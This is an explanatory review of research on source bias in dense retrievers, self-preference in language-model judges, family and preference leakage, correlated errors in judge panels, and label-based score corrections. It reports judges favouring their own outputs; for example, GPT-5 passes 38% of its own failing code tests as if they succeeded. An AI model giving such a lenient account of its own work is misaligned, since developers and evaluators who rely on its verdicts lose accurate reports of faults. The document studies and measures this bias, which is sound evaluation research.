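Wang and colleagues studied finished retrievers. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, February 2026) compared retrievers before and after training on labelled examples of relevant passages. If source bias came from the underlying language model, it should already be present before this training.

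They started with four retrievers trained without human relevance labels. They fine-tuned copies on MS MARCO, a widely used set of queries with passages labelled as relevant, and on the human-written or machine-rewritten version of the test collection's training passages. For Contriever's MS MARCO version, they used an existing public release. The table gives relative gaps based on the top-ranked passage, and a negative value means the retriever favoured machine text.

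| Test collection | Retriever | Before fine-tuning | After MS MARCO | After human-written passages | After machine rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | −10.0% | −16.7% |
| SciFact | Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | −16.5% | −57.1% |
| SciFact | AugTriever TQGen+ | −11.3% | −75.9% | +17.1% | −24.5% |
| SciFact | AugTriever All | +8.4% | −71.4% | −10.2% | −54.8% |
| NQ320K | E5 | +51.0% | −17.2% | +43.7% | −5.7% |
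| NQ320K | Contriever | +17.7% | −22.6% | +96.4% | −49.7% |
| NQ320K | AugTriever TQGen+ | −95.6% | +7.4% | +46.4% | +16.1% |
| NQ320K | AugTriever All | −91.3% | −5.3% | +32.6% | −3.6% |

The last two columns give the clearest comparison, because the retriever and the meaning of the training passages stay the same and only the source of the wording changes. In all eight rows, training on rewrites moved the preference towards machine text. An inherited preference for predictable text would not explain this shift.

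The MS MARCO results show a less consistent shift towards machine text than Xion and Nejdl describe. Seven of the eight gaps ended up negative, but three of the eight moved towards human text. Some percentages also rest on very few successes. After MS MARCO, AugTriever TQGen+ put the correct human passage first for 3.0% of SciFact's 300 questions (about 9) and the rewrite first for 6.7% (about 20).

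*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, April 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study. The researchers measured the weighted share of human passages in the top five results minus the weighted share of machine passages, on a scale from −1 to 1. Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and test set. Three retrievers without such training favoured it in 16 of 42 combinations before fine-tuning on MS MARCO and in 38 of 42 afterwards. In both studies, fine-tuning often moved retrievers towards a fairly mild preference for machine text, even when some had started with a much stronger one.

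Length contributes to the results but does not explain them either. The machine rewrites were usually shorter than the originals, and retrievers tend to favour short passages. When Huang and colleagues used rewrites longer than the originals, the preference for the rewrites shrank but remained in 64 of the 70 combinations.

### Changing the negative examples

These comparisons show that training matters, but they don't show what the retrievers learn from it. During training, a retriever receives a query, a relevant passage and some other passages, called *negatives*, and learns to score the relevant one highest. In the ideal case, its score for a passage is the logarithm of how much more likely that passage is among relevant passages than among negatives, plus a constant for each query. Any difference between the two groups can therefore affect the score, even if it has nothing to do with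 the query.

Suppose 60% of relevant passages have a polished style but only 40% of negatives with comparable content do. Polish then adds ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, to a passage's score, and its absence subtracts the same amount. If machine rewrites are usually polished, they will rank higher even though nobody labelled machine text as more relevant.

Huang and colleagues found that relevant passages in MS MARCO had lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, by about 0.21 standard deviations, and contained slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites also had lower perplexity than the human originals, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and contained rarer words.

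To test whether such differences cause source bias, they trained retrievers with different negatives. Some were passages that people had labelled as relevant to other queries, and so shared the general qualities of relevant passages. Others were *hard negatives* drawn from the wider collection, passages that resemble a correct answer closely enough to be difficult to reject.

| Source of negatives | Hard negatives? | Source preference | Retrieval accuracy |
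|---|---|---|---|
| Passages relevant to other queries | No | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Both sources | Some | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Wider collection | Yes | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Passages relevant to other queries | Yes | −0.023 | 0.478 |

In the first three rows, the source of the negatives and their difficulty change together, so either could explain why the preference varies. In the last row, the negatives are hard but come from passages relevant to other queries, and the preference is as weak as in the first row. Source bias in this experiment therefore depends on how the negatives differ from relevant passages in general, not on how hard they are.

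This is the best evidence for the training-data account, but it does not rule out perplexity as an explanation. Low perplexity is one of the properties that distinguish relevant passages, so retrievers may learn to reward it. In that case, Wang and colleagues were partly right that retrievers respond to perplexity, but wrong that this response is inherent in the retriever.

Direct tests suggest that perplexity has at most a small effect on relevance scores. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, Huang and colleagues found correlations of −0.02 to −0.03 between the two. Most of those documents differ in subject, though, which could hide an effect of perplexity on how two versions of the same passage score.

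Xion and Nejdl attached a word-predicting layer to each retriever and checked whether, of the two versions, the one that this layer predicted better also received the higher relevance score. For Contriever on SciFact, it did 42.2% of the time before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterwards, both below the 50% expected by chance. This is evidence against perplexity as the explanation for the scores, provided that the attached layer still works properly with a retriever whose embeddings have changed.

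The two 2026 studies also report conflicting results for one training set. In Xion and Nejdl's experiment, training on human-written passages from Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, made all four retrievers favour human text. Huang and colleagues tested a public retriever trained only on Natural Questions, and it favoured machine text on all 14 test sets, with an average of −0.263. Neither study tested possible explanations for the difference. The negatives used in training may have differed. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers may also have learned the wording of the human originals, because they were tested on the same collection that supplied their training passages.

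Huang and colleagues call relevance training one plausible contributor to source bias. They also tried a correction that doesn't depend on a theory about perplexity. They averaged the differences between the embeddings of machine rewrites and their human originals, then removed that direction from every passage's embedding. Across five retrievers and five collections, 51% of the original bias remained, compared with 65% after Wang and colleagues' perplexity correction.

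## Language models judging their own and similar models' answers

A log-likelihood score is high only for text that the reader model finds predictable. A language model acting as a judge instead follows instructions and returns a verdict, so it could prefer an answer it would never have written. In practice, judges often favour their own answers. Researchers disagree about how much of this is bias, because a model's own answers may actually be better, or it may be guessing because it can't judge them well.

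### How a model gives a verdict

Judges mostly work in one of three formats. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees a question with two answers and replies "A" or "B". Researchers can also look at the probabilities it assigns to those two tokens, so that 0.55 for A counts as a weak preference. The order of the answers strongly affects the verdict. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial models as judges, and each changed its verdict in more than 45% of cases when the answers were swapped. Researchers usually correct for this by asking twice, once in each order, and averaging each answer's probabilities.

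In *direct scoring*, the judge sees one answer and scores it, for example from 1 to 10. The order of answers can't affect the score because the judge sees only one, but one judge's 7 may be another's 5. In *rubric-based* judging, the judge answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text avoids commas or tells the patient to go to hospital. The score is the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted.

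### Recognition and answer quality

Self-preference became a research topic of its own with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They had language models summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries it had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries more often than chance and rated them higher. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries, self-preference grew roughly in line with recognition. The models are long outdated, but many later studies have tested the idea that judges favour text because they recognise it.

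The difficulty is that the best writer in a comparison ought to choose its own answer. Chen and colleagues put this in a formula. Let δ be how much better the judge's answer is than its rival's, and b the extra credit the judge gives its own work. The probability that it chooses its own answer is then

σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A judge chooses its own answer 73% of the time if that answer is better and the judge is unbiased (δ = 1, b = 0), or if the two answers are equally good and the judge is biased toward its own (δ = 0, b = 1). We can't use the win rate a judge gives itself to distinguish these cases.

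They solved this by subtracting the win rate that the judge's answers deserve according to *gold labels*. In the example, this leaves 0 points for the first judge and 23 for the second. The labels combined the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which are also readers. The labels agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test questions.

Comparing a judge's ratings with gold labels can change the conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, slightly below the 54.5% given by the gold labels, so it slightly underrated itself. Without the gold labels, it would have seemed to favor itself mildly, because Llama as judge gave the same Qwen answers 50.0%. Among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, overstated its own win rate by 41.7 points, while the one with 14 billion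 overstated its own by 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased.

### Judges that are guessing

A weak judge can get a high score on this measure without favouring itself. Suppose a small model's answers win 8% of comparisons according to the gold labels, but the model cannot tell good answers from bad and picks at random. It will choose its own answer 50% of the time, which is 42 points above the gold-label rate.

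Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed a control for this in January 2026. They took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a reference answer, either because it was wrong or because the gold labels preferred the reference. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same reference. A judge that is only guessing should vote for both losing answers equally often. If s(y, r) is the probability that the judge chooses y over the reference r, the excess on one question is

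Δ = s(own losing answer, r) − s(other model's losing answer, r).

Self-preference is the average of Δ over all such questions. For example, if the judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance and another model's wrong answer a 45% chance, the excess is 15 points.

The table gives some of their results. The control column is the first percentage minus the published excess. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions, MMLU and MATH-500 are tests with known answers, and XSum is one of the news collections from the 2024 experiments.

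| Task | Judge | Chooses its own losing answer | Chooses another model's losing answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
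| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 70B | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
| XSum | GPT-4 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The first row is almost exactly what coin flips would produce. The AlpacaEval rows use the answers and gold labels that Chen and colleagues released, but lead to the opposite conclusion about size. The small judges are no more likely to accept their own losing answers than someone else's, while the 32-billion-parameter judge is about twice as likely to. The two measures differ in scope, because the gold-label score also covers questions that the judge deserved to win, where harshness towards its own answers can offset leniency elsewhere.

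The control also reverses the 2024 result on news summaries, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both more likely to choose other models' inferior summaries than their own inferior ones. Each row is based on 59 to 173 summaries, and the gold labels came from GPT-5, which is related to both judges. If GPT-5 overrates summaries from related models, those it still marked as inferior may have been unusually poor, which would lower the excess.

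The published results support reading the best-known number from Roytburg and colleagues, 89.6%, as the average share of measured self-preference that judge uncertainty explains. The average percentage drop over the 50 combinations of judge and task outside news summaries is 89.55%. The paper's introduction describes the number this way, and its conclusion agrees, with 10.4% left over. The abstract, however, reads as if 89.6% were the amount of self-preference covered by the results that remain statistically significant.

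Even with that meaning, the figure doesn't show that nine tenths of self-preference is an illusion. A drop can exceed 100% when the excess turns negative, and capping such drops at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. The starting point also makes the control look more effective than it is, because a judge that chooses at random starts with 50% "self-preference" and the control removes all of it. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge is clearly biased, yet its measured self-preference still falls by 47%. A more informative result is that 28 of the 54 combinations still show a statistically significant excess.

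The control assumes that the two losing answers are about equally bad, but one could contain an obvious mistake and the other a subtle one. Roytburg and colleagues repeated part of the analysis using only control answers that reached the same wrong final answer, and again using only models of similar accuracy. They report broadly consistent results, with more statistical noise. The assumption is harder to check for open-ended tasks, which have no final answer to match.

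### Criteria that a program can check

Asking which answer is better leaves room for taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether self-preference persists when the criteria are objective. Twelve models judged one another's responses to IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For the programming problems, each test of the code became a yes-or-no criterion.

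One measure of self-preference divides the share of a judge's own failures that it wrongly marks as passed by the average of the same share for models outside its family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct.

A judge can be accurate overall and still favor its own code. Suppose it gives 1,000 verdicts, including 10 on tests that its own code failed and 200 on tests that other models' code failed. It wrongly passes 4 of its own 10 failures (40%) and 4 of the other 200 (2%), so it is 20 times as likely to pass a failure of its own. If it also wrongly fails 22 tests that the code had passed, it has made 30 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts and is 97% accurate.

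GPT-5 wrongly judged that its own code had passed 128 of the 337 tests it failed, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. Its code passed about 94% of all tests, so its own failures account for only about half a percent of the verdicts. Errors on these failures barely affect an overall accuracy figure, but they matter a great deal to a developer using GPT-5 to find faults in code that GPT-5 wrote.

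The bugs left by a model that codes well may be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio without any favouritism. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with single models of closer ability. The ratio was 6.2 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 5.5 (95% interval 3.1 to 12.8) on the 209 tests that both models' code had failed. Much of the twentyfold figure thus depends on the comparison group, but a fivefold difference is still large.

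These controls don't separate favouritism from the repeated mistakes that Kim and colleagues described, since GPT-5 may misread a problem both when it writes a program and when it judges that program. Such mistakes harm the evaluation as much as favouritism does, but hiding who wrote the program would not fix them.

Self-preference was weaker on IFEval. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrongly passed failures out of 32. On these prompts, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in direct scoring or rubric-based judging.

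Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a medical benchmark with human-written criteria that often call for judgment. With a majority vote of five models as the reference, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would predict, which could easily decide a ranking of leading models. But the two Llama judges passed their own failures less often than those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80, so self-preference is not universal. A majority vote reduced self-preference on most of the objective tests but did not eliminate it.

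Having the judge reason more does not reliably reduce self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% at the default setting to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Roytburg and colleagues found that writing out reasoning before the verdict reduced excess self-preference for some judges and increased it for others.

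### Eight judges and the same medical answers

Another way to control for quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its own model gave it from the average rank the other seven gave it. A positive difference means the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did on average.

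All eight models did so, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The table shows six of the models. The average places follow from the published win rates and differences.

| Model | Average place from its own judge | Average place from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
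| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

Guessing could explain some of this, but not most of it. A judge that ranked at random would place every answer at 4.5 on average, which would raise weak answers and lower strong ones. This could produce the small positive differences for the two Qwen models, but not those for Opus and Terra, because the other judges already placed their answers well above the middle. Guessing also could not move Sol's answers from 4.7 to 1.7.

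Simpler measures would have been misleading. Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also put Opus first overall. Qwen 3.5 won only 30.2% of the comparisons it judged involving its own answers, so it would have wrongly appeared unbiased. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a 0-to-5 rubric, but ranked them more than two places higher. Rubric scores depend on how strict a judge is in general, while rankings don't, because every judge assigns the same eight places.

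The ranks still don't establish which judge is right. Sol may reward something valuable that the other judges overlook, and physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. A judge may also have standards that differ from the panel's and that its own answers meet. Ansari and colleagues checked one version of this by removing the five grading criteria for 100 of the questions. Without them, the average difference was 1.26 places, so the criteria were not the source of the difference.

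The effect was smaller in simulated consultations, where the same models played the doctor and then ranked the conversations. The average difference was 0.53 to 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

### Familiar text, recognition and labels

One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that model judges rated text with low perplexity, meaning text they could easily predict, more highly than people did. A model's own text tends to be easy for it to predict, so its verdicts would favor its own answers, as likelihood scores do.

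Some evidence suggests that wording contributes to self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, the amount by which the small Llama 3.1 model favored its own answers beyond the gold labels fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Predictability does not seem to fully explain self-preference, though. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, but close to 1 on the other two benchmarks.

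*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Each model had recognisable habits, since a simple classifier could identify the source of a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

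Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But Kimi K2.6, the judge with the largest gap, made selections that nearly every other judge also rated highly. After adjusting for selection quality and each judge's strictness, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges but let the effect vary between them also found no significant average self-preference, although individual judges differed considerably.

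Chae and colleagues count this as evidence against the familiarity account, because a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. This conclusion is stronger than the design supports. The familiarity account concerns how predictable the text is, and every selection used the same ready-made sentences in shuffled order. If models give other models' answers lower scores because the phrasing is unfamiliar, self-preference should disappear in this experiment.

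The second proposed cause is recognition. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On programming problems, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judges correctly claimed as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. Recognition could explain this large gap, but judges could also be claiming outputs because they rate them highly.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, also published in August, show that models often do this. They asked up to 21 models either which of two texts was their own or which was better. Models that were good at picking out their own text also tended to prefer it, and differences in preference accounted for 61 to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the task type. Models easily "recognised" their text beside a weaker model's but did worse than chance beside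 a stronger model's, apparently because they claimed the better text as their own. Preference does not fully explain recognition, however. When the researchers estimated accuracy against equally capable models, 17 of 23 model configurations were clearly above chance in side-by-side comparisons.

St. Amand and colleagues tested whether recognition can cause self-preference by training three models to pick out their own text and then using them as judges on AlpacaEval. After training on side-by-side comparisons of chatbot answers, one model ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and a second ranked its own 0.45 places higher. The third, a small Llama model, ranked its own answers lower than before in five of seven training conditions.

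In a further test, they trained the first model to claim a Qwen model's text as its own. When it then acted as a judge, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. So a model can come to prefer whichever text it has learned to call its own. But the effect was largest when the training task most resembled judging, so the models may have learned to pick a certain kind of text whatever they were asked. The experiment shows that such training can create a bias, but not that ordinary judges are biased because they recognize their own text.

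Telling a judge who wrote an answer can also change the scores it gives. In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections of story ingredients that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the other label, whether or not it was true. The true source changed scores by only 0.02 points. Most judges both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. For research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

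In the medical experiment, by contrast, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when Ansari and colleagues showed which model had written each answer. A model's name may not have the same effect as the words "your own", because a judge does not necessarily identify that name as its own, but neither experiment tested this.

Most of the tests above hid authorship, so labels cannot explain self-preference in them. Wording and shared mistakes seem more likely explanations, because both can affect the score even if the judge doesn't identify the author. Labels matter more in systems that ask a model to review "your previous answer", because that phrase alone may raise the score.

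### From families to measured similarity

If wording and shared mistakes drive the bias, it should extend to similar models. In the programming tests of Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed the failures of its relative GPT-oss-120B at 12 times the rate for unrelated models. When GPT-oss-120B was the judge, the ratio was 6 for its own failures and 9 for GPT-5's. Recognition of its own text can't easily explain why it was more lenient towards its stronger relative than towards itself, but the result is easy to explain if GPT-5's mistakes are subtle and the two models share misconceptions. This *family preference* was much weaker for most other judges, and the Llama judges again showed the reverse on HealthBench.

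A family name is a crude guide to similarity. Two models from one company may have had very different training, and two from different companies may have learned from much the same data. Goel and colleagues instead measured similarity from the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Their measure, *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. It is

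κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws at random from its own probabilities. For one question, this is the sum over the options of p(option) × q(option), where p and q are the two models' probabilities, and c_obs is the average over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two models with independent errors would reach. If they give the right answer average probabilities of a and b, and each question has k options, then

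c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where they happen to choose the same wrong option. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means as much agreement as accuracy alone would produce, and a negative value means less.

Two models might agree on 65% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, and κ is about zero. If each is right only half the time, the expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3, or about 0.33, and κ is about 0.48. Only the weaker pair shares many mistakes, even though the raw agreement is the same in both cases.

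Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the free-form answers of 39 models. The marks each judge gave correlated with the models' CAPA similarity to that judge, at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation reflects ability, because better models earn higher marks and may also resemble a capable judge more closely. When the researchers held accuracy constant, the correlation weakened but remained, so judges still tended to give higher marks to models that made the same mistakes as they did.

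### Preference leakage through training data

A judge can also influence a model through the model's training data. Developers often train a smaller *student* model on answers written by a larger *teacher*, because this is much cheaper than paying people to write them. If they then use the teacher as the judge, it may favour the student for having picked up its habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025), by Li, Sun and colleagues, named this problem.

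The basic test trains two students from the same base model, one on teacher A's answers and the other on teacher B's. Both teachers then compare the two students' answers. Suppose A gives its own student a win rate of 60%, while B gives it 45%. Both judged the same answers, so at least one teacher is misjudging them. If each teacher favours its own student, leakage is the likely explanation, but measuring each teacher's share of the gap would require an outside standard.

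Li, Sun and colleagues found, in several pairs of teacher models, that a teacher acting as judge tended to favour answers from its own students, the models trained on its outputs. The bias also appeared when the judge was derived from the teacher or came from the same model family. The judges were poor at recognising their students' answers, which again suggests that a judge can favour a style without identifying its source.

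Leakage is harder to guard against than plain self-preference. A developer can easily avoid using a model to judge itself, but many developers do not disclose which other models' answers they trained on. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, through copied answers or overlapping training data. A judge may therefore also somewhat favour the "unrelated" models in a control group, which would make the measured bias too small.

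## Panels of judges and corrections from human labels

Evaluators usually deal with a biased judge by adding judges from other developers, in the hope that their biases differ, or by having people label some of the answers and using those labels to correct the judge's scores. A panel helps less than its size suggests, because the judges make many of the same mistakes. A correction can work well, but it can make a comparison worse if it uses error rates measured on another model's answers.

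### The effective number of votes

Suppose n judges mark an answer and the error of each has variance v. If the errors are independent, their average has variance v/n. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation r, the variance of the average is (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

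The panel counts as n votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/r.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The most common label among 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

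The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but identifying that judge requires labelled answers. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy or estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9%), whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

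Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since a third of the sample came from the pairs people disagreed on most. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. By the same measure, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the task.

Much larger panels do no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) gave 32 models the same kinds of task and found that they were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. Because marking each answer right or wrong ignores how divided people were, the study also compared the panel's spread of answers with that of 100 people. On this measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would match only 2.4 to 4.0 people.

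Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation, 0.206, in a panel of ten judges, making the panel worth about 3.5 independent votes. The judges were five small open models, each used with two prompts to choose the better of two answers. On a subset of 400 questions, the panel's majority vote was right only 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93% of the time, although its errors had a correlation of 0.56 and it was worth only 1.4 votes. The effective number of votes measures how much independent evidence a panel provides but not how accurate its judges are, so a few accurate judges can beat a larger, more independent panel of poor ones.

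The number matters most for significance tests. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs of answers, each with ten votes, and tested whether one side of the pairs was better than the other. For one category of question, they found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as a single observation. The first figure is higher because treating the votes as independent counts the same evidence several times.

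### Model families as a cause of shared errors

In Kohli's panel, judges from different developers shared errors almost as much as judges from the same developer. The two pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, all combined judges from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, fewer than before.

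Hossain and colleagues found that the average correlation between judges from the same family was 0.078 lower than between judges from different families on one dataset, but 0.19 higher on another. Their ten-judge panel had only one model per family, so a "same-family" pair was one model with two prompts. The first result is therefore surprising, and it suggests that the prompt can change which mistakes a small model makes.

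The results for leading models suggest that capability matters more than a shared developer. Leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models, while a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. The experiment could not identify the cause. Strong judges may get the same hard questions wrong, but adjusting for each question's difficulty for the small models barely changed the correlation on this dataset.

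Li, Yu and Li found that mixing judges from different developers helped on some tasks but not others. Choosing judges by their actual answers worked better. Starting with the five or seven most accurate judges, they could always make the panel more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate by replacing one or two. The judges they removed ranked among the top six individually, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower. But they chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

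Family has a clearer effect on which answers a judge favours. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four. For the same candidate, the judge from its own family gave 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than the other three did. Averaged over four judges, this adds only 0.9 to 2.1 points, and these bonuses largely offset one another if every candidate has one judge from its family on the panel. A candidate with no such judge is at a disadvantage. Changing the composition of a panel balanced by family altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes.

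### What a committee does to self-preference

Pombal and colleagues tested a committee of five judges, the largest from each of five model families, and took the majority verdict. The table shows each member's self-preference ratio (1 means no self-preference) next to the committee's ratio for that member's answers.

| Member | Programming, alone | Programming, committee | Instructions, alone | Instructions, committee |
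|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

The committee significantly lowered the ratio for four of the five members on the programming problems. No member's reduction was significant on the instruction-following prompts, though most had little self-preference to remove.

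The committee still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges must have passed each of these failures. Pombal and colleagues found that the five judges agreed more than chance would predict even on tests that every model's code had failed. This agreement can only come from shared mistakes, and they conclude that it explains part of the remaining self-preference.

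The committee's ratios also seem to reflect how hard the failures are to spot. The ratios for Gemma and Llama are well below 1, and a committee has no obvious reason to be biased against its own members. Some of GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 is therefore probably due to subtler bugs rather than favouritism.

Pombal and colleagues attribute the committee's benefit mainly to having accurate judges. Their regression over 2,497 possible committees doesn't support this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the ratio of the committee's verdicts. In the regression, more accurate members had higher ratios.

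### Correcting a score with human labels

A panel can dilute a bias, but only an outside standard can show how large the bias is. Suppose people label a sample of answers as right or wrong, and the judge marks the same sample. Let h be the judge's *hit rate*, the share of right answers it accepts, and c its *correct-rejection rate*, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts hθ of all answers correctly and (1 − c)(1 − θ) of them wrongly, so the share it accepts is

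p = hθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ) = (h + c − 1)θ + (1 − c).

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (h + c − 1).

The denominator is again J, the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in p, h or c.

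*Prediction-powered inference* avoids this division. It takes the judge's average score over all the answers and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overstated the score on the labelled ones. For example, a judge might accept 62.5% of 10,000 answers. On a random 300 of them, it accepts 64% and people accept 51%. The judge's overstatement is 13 points, so the estimate is 49.5%. The method doesn't need a theory of the judge's errors, but the labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers being scored.

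A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human score on labelled answers + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on labelled answers).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method (51 + 62.5 − 64 = 49.5), and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ moves towards 0 for a poor judge, so the result is at worst about as good as using the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples even basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

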